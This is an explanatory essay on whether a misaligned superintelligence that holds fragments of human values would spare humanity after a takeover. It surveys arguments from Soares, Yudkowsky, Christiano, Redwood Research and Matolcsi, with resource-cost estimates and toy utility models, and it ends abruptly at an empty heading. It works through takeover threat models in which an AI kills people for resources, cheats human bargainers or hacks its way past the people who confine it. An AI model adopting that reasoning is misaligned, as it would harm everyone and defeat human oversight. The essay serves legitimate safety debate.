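# Would misaligned AI systems with partly human values leave humans alive?

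## What partial alignment means, and why an indifferent AI is expected to kill

Misaligned AI is artificial intelligence whose goals differ, by a little or a lot, from those its developers or humanity would endorse. Researchers who worry about it often imagine a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's resources against human wishes. Some expect the AI would then kill everyone. Others expect that systems which learned from human writing would care about people a little, and that this would be enough for them to spare humanity, because doing so would mean giving up almost nothing.

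Suppose that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, takes control. It wants most of the cosmos for projects that no human would have chosen, but it also mildly prefers that the people now alive not die. This AI is clearly misaligned, but it is also partly aligned, because one of its goals tracks human welfare. If that mild preference is enough for people to go on living tolerably while the AI pursues its other goals, then the AI is humane in the sense that matters to the dispute.

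"Partly aligned" can describe very different minds. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object to treating alignment as a single scale. An AI might hold all human values but give them little weight, and so devote only a small share of its resources to them. It might instead hold only fragments of human values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the liking for novelty, and so repeats one "best" day forever. They also imagine one with drives resembling curiosity and conservationism, which preserves humanity but edits it to suit itself. Or an AI might merely behave well in the situations its training covered. Any of these AIs could act nicely 95 percent of the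 time today, so that figure is a poor guide to how much of the future the AI would leave to people.

### Where a language model's dispositions come from

Most of the hope that AI will care slightly about humans rests on how developers make large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and AI agents. In the first stage, called pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable numbers takes in a stretch of text from a very large and mostly human collection and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then shifts the numbers slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of document. To predict a parent's letter or an argument over a will, it has to learn a lot about what people want and how they treat one another. It also learns to predict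 the cruelty and indifference in the collection.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system attempts a task without being told how to do it, receives a reward signal, and is modified by the training process so that it scores better next time (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the philosophical arguments, in *Artificial Intelligence*). This can go wrong in two ways. The reward may fail to capture what the designer wanted, as when a system that earned points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them and never finished the race. Or the reward may be fine, but the system may still learn a goal that fits only the training situations. An agent trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to collect shields, and it kept collecting them in worlds that had no monsters. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case for alarm, generalises from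 such failures. It argues that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and that training tends to produce unpredictable stand-ins for the intended goal, much as natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar rather than a wish to be well nourished.

A pretrained model can write in anyone's voice, so companies train it further to write as one consistent character, a helpful assistant. This human-like character is the model's persona, and the model acts it out when it writes or takes actions. The persona of a current assistant usually appears to care about people, but people disagree about whether anything beneath it does. In the discussion under his essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares said that a model's skill at predicting how a caring human sounds is not much evidence that its underlying cognition cares. A commenter answered that this fits a purely pretrained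 model better than a finished assistant, because later training biases the assistant towards some kinds of text, which the commenter saw as a rudimentary way of valuing them. Soares replied that a model can produce all sorts of moral intuitions without containing any clean concept of human good that would turn out well if a superintelligence optimised for it.

### What can happen to people after a takeover

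Takeover and extinction are separate events. AI Impacts, a project that maps arguments about the future of AI, describes two branches in its version of the case for AI risk. In one, superhuman AI destroys humanity. In the other, AI systems gradually gain control of the future because power and resources flow to the more intelligent party. Both branches lead to what AI Impacts calls an "extinction-level bad future", but the gradual one could happen without anyone being killed.

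*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the research organisation Redwood Research, uses narrower terms. A takeover happens when AIs that egregiously defy their developers' intentions, and that no other human group controls, seize effectively all power. Power that AIs gain through deals with humans does not count if they largely honour those deals. A person counts as dead if the AI kills them, rewires them without their informed consent into someone with wildly different preferences, or digitises their brain in a way they would reject on reflection. Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years as a result of the takeover.

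Whether an outcome counts as survival depends on such definitions. Soares does not count it as survival if the AI replaces humanity with an optimised facsimile. A reply to the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a stingy superintelligence that lets everyone die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. The commenter considers humanity's future preserved in that case, while granting that everyone now living has been killed.

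The worst outcome is extinction, and the second worst is mass death with some survivors. To win, an AI might release a pandemic or carry out threats, then stop once it no longer needed to kill. The survivors might live in a shelter while the AI's industry ruined the oceans and the biosphere.

Permanent disempowerment is the middle outcome, in which humanity survives but never again controls more than a small share of the resources it could have had. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that life would probably be comfortable if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of what farmers want from them, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing from people and so would have no such reason to make their lives bad. The loss would be in scale, since humanity would get only a sliver of the reachable universe, which the essay puts at about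 4 billion galaxies. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so human minds could never grow to match the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when resources run out everywhere, a small share would also support fewer and shorter lives.

The best of the four outcomes is shared power, where human preferences significantly affect what happens. This would hardly count as a takeover under Redwood's definition, which requires the AIs to hold effectively all power.

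One commenter on the disempowerment essay called its middle outcome a fragile equilibrium, because extinction would follow, quickly or slowly, if the AIs valued people a little less, and they would begin to share power if they valued people a little more. This suggests that the outcomes on the list are ordered by how much the AIs care about people, but mass death doesn't fit that order because it depends heavily on how the AI wins. Redwood Research expects a weaker AI to kill a larger fraction of people, since it would have more trouble winning otherwise. A very small wish to keep humans alive would do little to restrain an AI during a struggle, so it mainly protects people from an AI that has already won.

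### The argument from indifference

The classic arguments about AI risk are mostly about power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reconstructed what he saw as the core of the concern as a six-premise argument. Its background claim is that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans. But an AI with power over humans might still leave them alone. Soares's essay addresses the step from an AI being in control to everyone dying, assuming the AI is truly indifferent to humans and to sentient life generally.

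The argument that an indifferent AI would kill people starts from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. It holds that an AI could be arbitrarily intelligent and have more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill in finding the best means to an end, which does not determine what end to pursue. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays better than any human and never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this instrumental kind of intelligence. But they argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals, and that such an AI would seek ethical coherence and might abandon a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues are not persuaded, because many people in history have threatened large parts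 of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

The thesis has a more serious limitation, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised in 2015. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but safety depends on the goals that real systems will have, and human intentions and training materials constrain those goals. MIRI's statement, in the version posted on the forum LessWrong as *The problem* (2025), tries to close this gap partly by claiming that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, and that most states of the world it could aim for are incompatible with human life. Because developers do not choose goals at random, this argument also depends on MIRI's claim that training yields unpredictable stand-ins for whatever developers intend.

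Gathering resources helps with nearly all goals. Steve Omohundro, and later Bostrom, noticed that certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, serve a wide variety of final goals. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI that only wants to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or to pay for more computers to search for proofs. It would also have reason to stop humans from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would mean fewer theorems. In MIRI's comparison, an AI trying to move a ball up a hill has the same reason to deal with a human in its path as with a wall.

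Philosophers have disputed parts of this argument. J. Dmitri Gallow finds that only some of the proposed subgoals are convergent. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself for fear that it could not control its improved successor's goals. Neither objection weakens the argument much here, because an AI that has already taken over needs only a use for more matter and energy. Eric Drexler raises a more fundamental objection, that developers can and should build advanced AI with no goals in the relevant sense. Carlsmith answers that systems that pursue goals are very useful for complex real-world work, so developers may build them deliberately, or training may produce them unintentionally.

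An indifferent AI is expected to kill people because they are made of resources it could use and depend on resources it could take. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". The biosphere also stores energy, which an AI could burn to get its projects going sooner. Soares argues that it would do this even though the sun holds far more energy, because it can use both and will harvest anything that yields more energy than it takes to collect. Even if it left the biosphere alone, taking the sun's output would freeze the Earth. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with much of the essay, thinks it more likely that rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate as a by-product. Redwood Research also expects the deaths to come mainly as a by-product of industrial expansion, perhaps through boiling oceans. The argument therefore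 holds even if the more exotic engineering proves impractical.

Soares adds that people, having just built one superintelligence, might build another that could be a real problem for the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring clever antagonists forever. This is the weakest part of the case. One commenter pointed out that destroying human technology would also remove the threat, though it would collapse the supply chains that keep most of the world's 8 billion people alive. Another estimated that assigning several superintelligent guards to every human would take a trivial share of the AI's resources. The fear of a rival makes most sense early on, while the AI's hold on power is still uncertain.

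People often object that humans have not killed all the cows. Soares replies that we lack the skill to turn a cow's matter into something we would like better, and that the cow population may collapse once laboratories can grow meat. Likewise, an AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment, would gain nothing by bargaining with that person. The number of horses fell steeply after the car arrived, and those that remain are alive largely because some people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI would similarly not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever it could make from them.

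So the argument has an exception, and most of the later dispute is about how broad it is. Redwood Research agrees with Soares that AIs with effectively all power, no concern for humans and no outside incentive to spare them would end up killing everyone. Christiano objects that the essay leaves out the premise its conclusion depends on. If sparing people takes as few resources as he believes, then even a tiny preference for their survival or for their deaths will outweigh the resources at stake. He knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that the AI has no such preference. Soares acknowledged in the discussion that his essay does not argue for the AI's indifference. He also said there, without defending it at length, that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own values, is almost as hard as solving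 the alignment problem entirely.

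## What it would cost an AI to let humanity live

Christiano's objection works only if sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources. The best-known estimate of how much it would take concerns sunlight. An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, but it would have to leave a gap to keep Earth lit. Earth's disc has an area of πR², where R is Earth's radius (6.4 million metres), and a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance d (150 billion metres) has an area of 4πd². The gap would therefore let through about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion.

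In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with no interest in Earth will not leave a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach the planet, because it would always lose some energy by doing so. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault can easily afford but will still refuse to give. Yudkowsky was answering enthusiasts for rapid AI development who claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big.

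Several readers disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Another noted that he couldn't afford $77 for everyone who might ask, whereas there is only one Earth. But Yudkowsky claims only that whether Arnault spends the money depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his wealth. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend $77 on.

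Yudkowsky does not dispute that an AI that wanted to keep humanity alive would need few resources to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so he estimates that 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is roughly two parts in a quadrillion of its output, and about 200,000 times less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. The estimate covers only the energy that bodies use, and growing food or making air in an artificial habitat would take more.

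An AI that spread through space could also use the light of many more stars. *A Map of the Universe*, a cosmology paper, estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. If those stars were all like the Sun, the sunlight that reaches Earth would be about one part in 4 × 10³⁰ of their combined light. An AI with ambitions on that scale would give up a negligible amount of light by sparing people, and the lost time would be a larger loss.

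### What a delay costs

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so there is a limit to how far light leaving today can ever travel. Astronomers call this limit the event horizon. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places it at a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. We can still see galaxies beyond it as they were long ago, but nothing we send now will reach them. More galaxies cross the horizon every year, so an AI that sets out later will reach fewer galaxies.

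In the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain comes from avoiding delay. He guessed that holding industry back enough to keep Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month than a year. He thought MIRI's picture of very fast growth, which he found implausible, would imply a delay of hours or days.

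The astronomy supports Christiano's range. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Simple geometry gives nearly the same answer. The horizon is about 16 billion light years away and, once we factor out the expansion, it closes in by one light year a year. A shrinking sphere loses volume proportionally three times as fast as radius, so the yearly loss is about three parts in 16 billion. A month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion. Christiano's range corresponds to delays of two days to five years.

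An AI loses more by waiting if expanding alien civilisations are also claiming galaxies. Matolcsi argues that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise claim. The table shows these shares on Yudkowsky's scale.

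| What the AI gives up | Share | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, out of the Sun's output | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |
| One month, out of the reachable universe | 1 in 60 billion | $3 |
| One year, out of the reachable universe | 1 in 5 billion | $34 |
| One year, with expanding aliens | at most 1 in 100 million | at most $1,700 |
| Christiano's range | 1 in a trillion to 1 in a billion | $0.17 to $170 |

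These are losses for an AI that values every galaxy equally and doesn't mind when it gets them. For an impatient AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to do by about 0.4 percent, more than 200 million times the loss in galaxies. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people.

The AI might also lose nothing by the delay. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would think for a long time before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could build its industrial base on Mars in the meantime. An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish some bounded task, would care little about the last few galaxies it could lose by waiting. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI with such modest goals would stay that way. Even a lazy AI might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the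 least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred strange goals, he expects that at least one of them will always benefit from a little more energy.

### The price during a takeover

All of this applies to an AI that has already won. An AI still fighting for control could lose much more than a few galaxies by sparing people. If killing them would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, sparing them would lose it, in expectation, one percent of the value of winning, about 600 million times the loss from a month's delay.

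Humans left alive could resist the AI or build a rival to it. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find killing most humans the easiest way to prevail, since it might have no other way to be sure they were harmless. He considers the problem negligible for a strong AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion.

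AIs could also fight each other. If all of them delay by a few days, their civilisation loses almost nothing, but an AI that delays alone may lose most of its share to the others. Suppose each faction's industry doubles every month. A faction that gives up a month to protect the human habitat will be half the size of its rival for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. It could kill people even if every faction would have preferred to keep them alive.

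Early on, all of the AI's industry is on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations already are. Matolcsi grants that the quickest way to start colonising space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. Later the AI could run its dirtiest industry elsewhere and leave Earth alone, but at the start any limit on industry on Earth would restrict all of its industry.

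The period when sparing people would require a large sacrifice from an AI could be short or long. Soares doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, sparing people would soon require little sacrifice, and his prediction that they die rests almost entirely on the AI not caring about them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a much slower route, in which the first AIs as capable as humans might refuse to build superintelligence until they knew how to align it, perhaps for decades. During that time they would lack an overwhelming advantage over people who had AIs of their own, and the essay describes a danger of conflict in that situation. One commenter thought such a pause very unlikely and expected any real AI to go ahead and build superintelligence.

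### Cheaper ways to keep humanity

An AI that wanted to preserve humanity could move people to habitats in space and take Earth apart. Everyone who got a place would live, but the move could take a lot of resources. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI willing to pay one dollar for a person's survival. That might be enough while Earth provides air and food. Once the AI started dismantling the planet, it would have to supply these complex products itself, and a dollar wouldn't pay for an evacuation. An AI willing to use only a small amount of resources might move a few thousand people and let the others die.

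The AI could instead scan everyone's brain, then run the scans on computers or rebuild the bodies when convenient. According to the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, this might require the least sacrifice from the AI of any way to preserve the people now alive, because it could start expanding its industry on Earth almost at once. People disagree about whether anyone would survive this, and under Redwood's definition of death the answer depends on the person's own considered view. Some people doubt that a copy of their mind would be them, and one commenter on the essay compared such a copy to a twin.

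The plan that would use the fewest resources is to let everyone die and restart humanity later from stored data, with AIs posing as humans to make up the first society. An AI could also keep a small breeding population alive, so that the species would continue without a break even though nearly everyone would die.

These options make it easier to believe that humanity will continue in some form. They are less reassuring for people alive today, because an AI that cares only slightly about "humanity" has a reason to choose whichever option satisfies that concern with the fewest resources. The AI would also have to decide early, while there were still people to scan or move.

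### Reasons to spare people without caring about them

An AI might spare people because it would gain something by doing so. *Message to Any Future AI*, which Alexey Turchin addressed to unfriendly AI in 2021, claims there are several such reasons. Sparing them would take so little that even a small gain could be enough.

The most obvious gain to an AI from letting humanity live is trade. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both benefit from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, they work 25 and 45. But the comparison assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its land. Being able to do useful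 work doesn't guarantee survival. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always cover the cost of their feed. Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land than by trading, and an AI could probably make more from Earth's sunlight than it could ever get by trading with people.

Some people have inferred from decision theory that a superintelligence would cooperate with its makers. Under some theories, an agent should choose as if its decision also determined what anyone able to predict it has already done. Two such agents can cooperate even if they meet only once and neither can punish the other for cheating. Soares argues in an essay that decision theory does not secure a good outcome for humans in this way. He says these agents cooperate because each gets more of what it wants, and that they would cheat a rock with "cooperate" written on it, since the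 rock does the same thing whatever they decide.

Soares thinks humans are in roughly the rock's position. Suppose people have an AI locked in a box and guess that there is a 50 percent chance it will give them half the universe in return for its freedom. They let it out because an expected quarter of the universe seems like a good deal. An AI that always meant to cheat would be let out for the same reason and would keep everything. To make a real bargain, people would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell whether it would keep its word, and Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead. In practice, he expects the AI to hack its way past them.

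Aliens would be harder to cheat than humans. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that killed its creators would look like a bad trading partner to any alien AI it met later. Another replied that aliens wouldn't be alarmed, because humans could never have negotiated with the AI. Soares thinks an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case aliens later wanted to buy the scans. He doesn't regard this as humanity trading with the AI, because any rescue would come from the aliens' kindness.

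Matolcsi's more developed proposal supposes that some civilisation like ours builds an aligned superintelligence. It could then run many simulations of worlds on the brink of advanced AI, realistic enough to fool a young AI that has just taken over. If that AI spares the humans and permanently rewrites itself never to harm them, before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real, the simulators give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on. An AI that takes over our world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it puts the probability at p, sparing Earth gains it 10p planets on average and loses it one planet with probability 1 − p, so the deal is worth taking if p is above one in eleven. If the AI's real loss from sparing humans is delay, Matolcsi would have the simulators increase the reward to cover it.

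In his essay, Soares mostly argues against weaker versions of this idea, such as threatening an AI with punishment inside a simulation, whereas Matolcsi's version relies on a reward. Soares also asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than anything else, such as building giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi finds this unconvincing because he thinks the people most likely to simulate present-day Earth are the descendants of a civilisation very like Earth's.

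The harder question is whether the survivors would have enough resources to trade. Soares frames this using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events split history into branches. Suppose a doomed branch is 75 coin flips away from success. Survivors then occupy about one branch in 4 × 10²². Only about 2 × 10²¹ stars are reachable, so even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they couldn't secure a single star for the people in doomed branches. Branches that split off longer ago would hold more survivors, but those survivors would have many other doomed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours. Other AIs could also be competing for the same resources.

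A commenter replied that survival can't be that rare if Soares's own work is worth doing. His birth depended on chance events 35 years ago, so if his work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, a small amount of luck back then must affect survival far more than 75 coin flips allow. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they started 50 years back, and said he meant his extreme figure for people who could already tell the machines were coming. This weakens his objection considerably, though the commenter admitted that if people survived in only one branch in 10 billion, they would still have little to offer.

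The survivors might also decide not to honor the deal, since they would be safe by then and no promise made today would bind them. One reader compared such a promise to a child vowing to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well keep the promise if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money, which is closer to what he is asking for. Soares dismissed the simulations as adding nothing to the argument. He still expects AI to kill everyone, with the caveat that aliens somewhere might trade for our stored minds.

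Matolcsi doesn't claim that the bargain would protect people during a takeover. He proposes reducing the number of planets the AI receives in proportion to the number of people it kills, but a few planets are worth little compared with a better chance of controlling the universe. He writes that an AI that accepted the bargain would have no reason to attack Papua New Guinea, but would still use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to controlling the world.

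## Whether a little caring is enough

An AI that cared about people would spare them without any bargain. If sparing them causes only a short delay, even a very weak concern for people seems strong enough to make the AI do it. In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued about whether it is strong enough in the comments under Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*.

### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

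The essay argues that humans happened to inherit the wish for a universe full of varied and happy minds, human or otherwise, and that an AI would not acquire it just by being intelligent. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the impression he got from the essay's stories that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all.

Christiano defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He was interested in tiny amounts, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species but too little for a big sacrifice. He put humanity's own kindness above one millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 percent confident that an AI's would be below one trillionth. They were therefore predicting a mind at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species anyone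 has observed, and he wanted to know what made humans so unusual.

He also expected small amounts of kindness to be common, because human preferences are a jumble of many separate drives. If an AI's preferences are a similar jumble, it has many chances to end up with one drive that is slightly kind. A drive that uses a trillionth of the AI's resources barely affects its performance, so training would do almost nothing to remove it. He allowed that an AI will stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious liability.

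Christiano argued that human kindness counts as one unbiased observation of how common kindness is among possible minds. Any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it, however kind the species is, so humans did not choose the question because they are kind. By contrast, he thought someone who predicts that AIs will like art because humans do could fairly be accused of treating a human quirk as universal. He granted that one observation is not much evidence, but he thought there was even less evidence that kindness is rare.

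Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, about ten by Christiano's count, including the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Yudkowsky inferred that other minds were unlikely to repeat them. Christiano argued instead that if ten unrelated factors each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have helpful accidents of their own. He also argued that the amount of kindness varies less from mind to mind when it comes from many small factors than when it depends on a single cause.

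Soares replied by renaming the property "pseudokindness", because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations. He granted that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences "in precisely the right way", they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would do it in that way.

Suppose the AI uses a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes. Many people would wish for things that wrecked their minds or killed them, and only the most careful would survive unharmed. An AI that satisfied a baby's current preferences might never let it grow up. Soares thinks that helping people properly means giving them what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their coherent extrapolated volition. But an AI could just as well go by what people say they want, or by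 what they choose.

Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into something greater that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship before they gave it what it wanted. If he is right, Christiano has no observed example of a pseudokind mind, because humans were his only one. The fish example also illustrates how a small budget can go unspent, since an agent will not spend even a millionth of its resources on one thing if something very similar appeals to it more.

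Christiano thought this misdescribed how people help. When someone tries to help a creature and the creature hates it, the helper tries something else. He said a few utilitarians might persist with help that its recipients considered as bad as murder, but most people would ask the creatures what they wanted and wouldn't kill them against their wishes. He called it misleading to say that respecting those wishes takes a rare and exact form of caring.

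Soares answered that the creatures might never object, because their preferences are not very consistent. They could agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who suddenly get the power to commit to those philosophies permanently. Christiano replied that the dispute was about outcomes as bad as death, and that a helper can avoid those by respecting autonomy and people's present wishes, without working out what anyone would want after long thought. Another commenter added that a helper who is afraid of ruining a weaker species can leave it alone.

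After the exchange, Soares said he put somewhat more weight on the possibility that an AI with arbitrary goals would preserve existing humans but warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought the chance was plausibly at least 1 in 1,000, based on the argument that it is common to have drives concerning existing agents, though he wasn't sure what his final view would be. He remained much more sceptical that such an AI would do right by people in the way a decent human would.

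### How much a small weight buys

A trillionth is a lot in the long run, because a trillionth of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach is about 2 billion, or one for every four people alive. One commenter took Christiano's trillionth to imply a small utopia in which everyone now living has a long and happy life.

Caring at the level of a trillionth may not be enough in the short run, because it justifies only about two days' delay and people may need a month. Christiano accepted that the answer at that level depends on whether people count being stored as brain data and revived later as survival. He didn't think anyone had to die at a billionth, which justifies about five years' delay. Soares said that most people he meets would call being stored this way death. He considered adding a footnote to his predictions to say that he did not rule out such storage.

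Neither man put his claims into equations, but a simple model of the author's own shows that the form of the AI's preferences matters as much as their strength. The AI keeps a share x of its resources and humanity gets a share y, with x + y = 1. The AI puts a small weight e on people.

Suppose first that each doubling of a share is worth the same to the AI, however large the share already is. Logarithms have this property, so the AI maximises

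(1 − e) ln x + e ln y.

At the best split, moving a little more to either side gains nothing, so (1 − e)/x = e/y. Since x = 1 − y, the solution is y = e, and a weight of one trillionth gets humanity exactly one trillionth of the budget. This matches Christiano's definition. He also described a mind as an economy of smaller agents, a fraction of them kind, which gives the same answer if each agent spends its own part of the budget. But the formula favors humanity because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero, so the AI regards leaving people with nothing as infinitely bad. An AI that cares very little about people need not regard it that way.

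If instead every unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the AI maximises

(1 − e)x + ey.

If e is the weight the AI gives humanity, moving a unit of resources to humanity gains the AI e and loses it 1 − e. Whenever e is below one half, the AI loses more than it gains, so humanity gets nothing, whether the weight is 49 percent or zero.

Both formulas treat humanity as something that can always use more. But staying alive takes a limited amount, so let c be the share needed to keep everyone alive, and let the AI maximise

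x + e · min(y/c, 1).

The last term rises steadily until humanity has c, then stays flat. Saving everyone is worth e to the AI and uses up c, so humanity gets c if e is greater than c, and otherwise nothing. If c is the month's delay, about one part in 60 billion, then a weight e of one billionth is about 60 times what is needed to save everyone, while one trillionth is about 17 times too small.

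This third formula best supports the view that a little caring is enough. People survive under it even if the AI gives them very little weight and wants as much as it can get for its other projects. Someone who has the second formula in mind will find that view absurd. People who disagree about whether a little caring is enough are partly disagreeing about which of these formulas is closer to a real AI.

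### When something else satisfies the AI better

In all three formulas, y stands for what humanity gets, but a real AI would have some learned notion of people, and other things might fit that notion better than people do. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this in the same discussion. He expects an AI that extends consideration to something human-like to have an exaggerated ideal in mind, which by its standards would deserve kindness more than current humans do. He speculated that a language model's ideal might be a mind far better than any human at producing internet text. Another commenter imagined an AI that copies everyone's momentary mental state and fills the universe with copies frozen in a moment of bliss.

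To put this in the model, let the AI also spend a share z on a substitute, so that x + y + z = 1. Each unit spent on the substitute satisfies the AI's notion of people k times as well as a unit spent on actual people, where k > 1. y + kz then replaces y in every formula.

| The AI's preference | Humanity's share without the substitute | What happens with the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − e) ln x + e ln y | e | Humanity gets 0 and the substitute gets e |
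| (1 − e)x + ey | 0 if e is below 1/2, everything if above | Humanity gets 0, and the substitute gets everything if e is above 1/(1 + k) |
| x + e · min(y/c, 1) | c if e is above c, otherwise 0 | Humanity gets 0, and the substitute gets c/k if e is above c/k |

Spending on the substitute now does more for the AI's goal than spending on people, so people get nothing in any row. A slightly better substitute (k = 1.01) has the same effect as a far better one (k = 1,000). With a larger e, the AI cares more and spends more, but all of that spending goes to the substitute, so even an AI with e close to 1, which we would ordinarily call devoted to people, would let them die.

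The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* claims that an AI with fragments of human values differs from one with all of them at a low weight. The difference is best understood as one between what an AI cares about and how much it cares. An AI with all human values at a low weight wants what people want, only less than it wants other things. If its other projects ever had all the resources they could use, people would get the rest. An AI with only some human values may care a great deal about the wrong thing. In that case nothing is left over for people, because the AI was never trying to provide what they want.

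The edited humans in the supplement are one such substitute. The AI would prefer them to the originals, much as a conservationist might prefer nature without its cruellest parasites. Nematodes, the most numerous animals, are another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might decide nearly all life forms count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Billions of nematodes can live on what one human needs, so k would be very large.

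The claim is logically correct. Whether it describes a likely AI depends on assumptions built into the model without argument, including that the AI is happy to have only one kind of thing. Suppose instead that it likes variety, and that its satisfaction is √y + √(kz). It then splits whatever it spends between people and the substitute in the ratio 1 to k. If the substitute is 1,000 times as good and the AI spends a billionth of its resources on the goal, people get about a trillionth. That is far more than zero, but still less than the AI would lose from the month's delay.

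The model also assumes that the AI looks for whatever scores highest on its notion of people. One commenter doubted that a realistic drive works like this. A kind person doesn't look for the act that would most strongly trigger their sense of kindness, and would object to replacing their neighbours with more lovable ones. An AI whose concern for people also guided how it revised its own ideas might reject substitutes for people for the same reason. The concern would have to keep guiding the AI as it changed itself, which Habryka thinks is unlikely.

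The most important assumption is that a replacement can count at all. Christiano defines kindness in terms of weak agents that already exist, and another participant stressed that, on this definition, they matter because they already exist. Designing a new mind later does nothing for them, however appealing that mind is. So for an AI that is kind in this sense, k is zero and the original results hold again.

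People often care about each other as particular individuals. Few would take a friend apart and rebuild them to taste, even if they could. The commenter who offered that example thought an AI would care about humans the way people care about a culture, not the way they care about friends. People may love a culture and still rewrite it heavily once they have the power. The outcome depends on whether the AI cares about particular people or about anything that fits a description people happen to fit.

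### How narrow the target is

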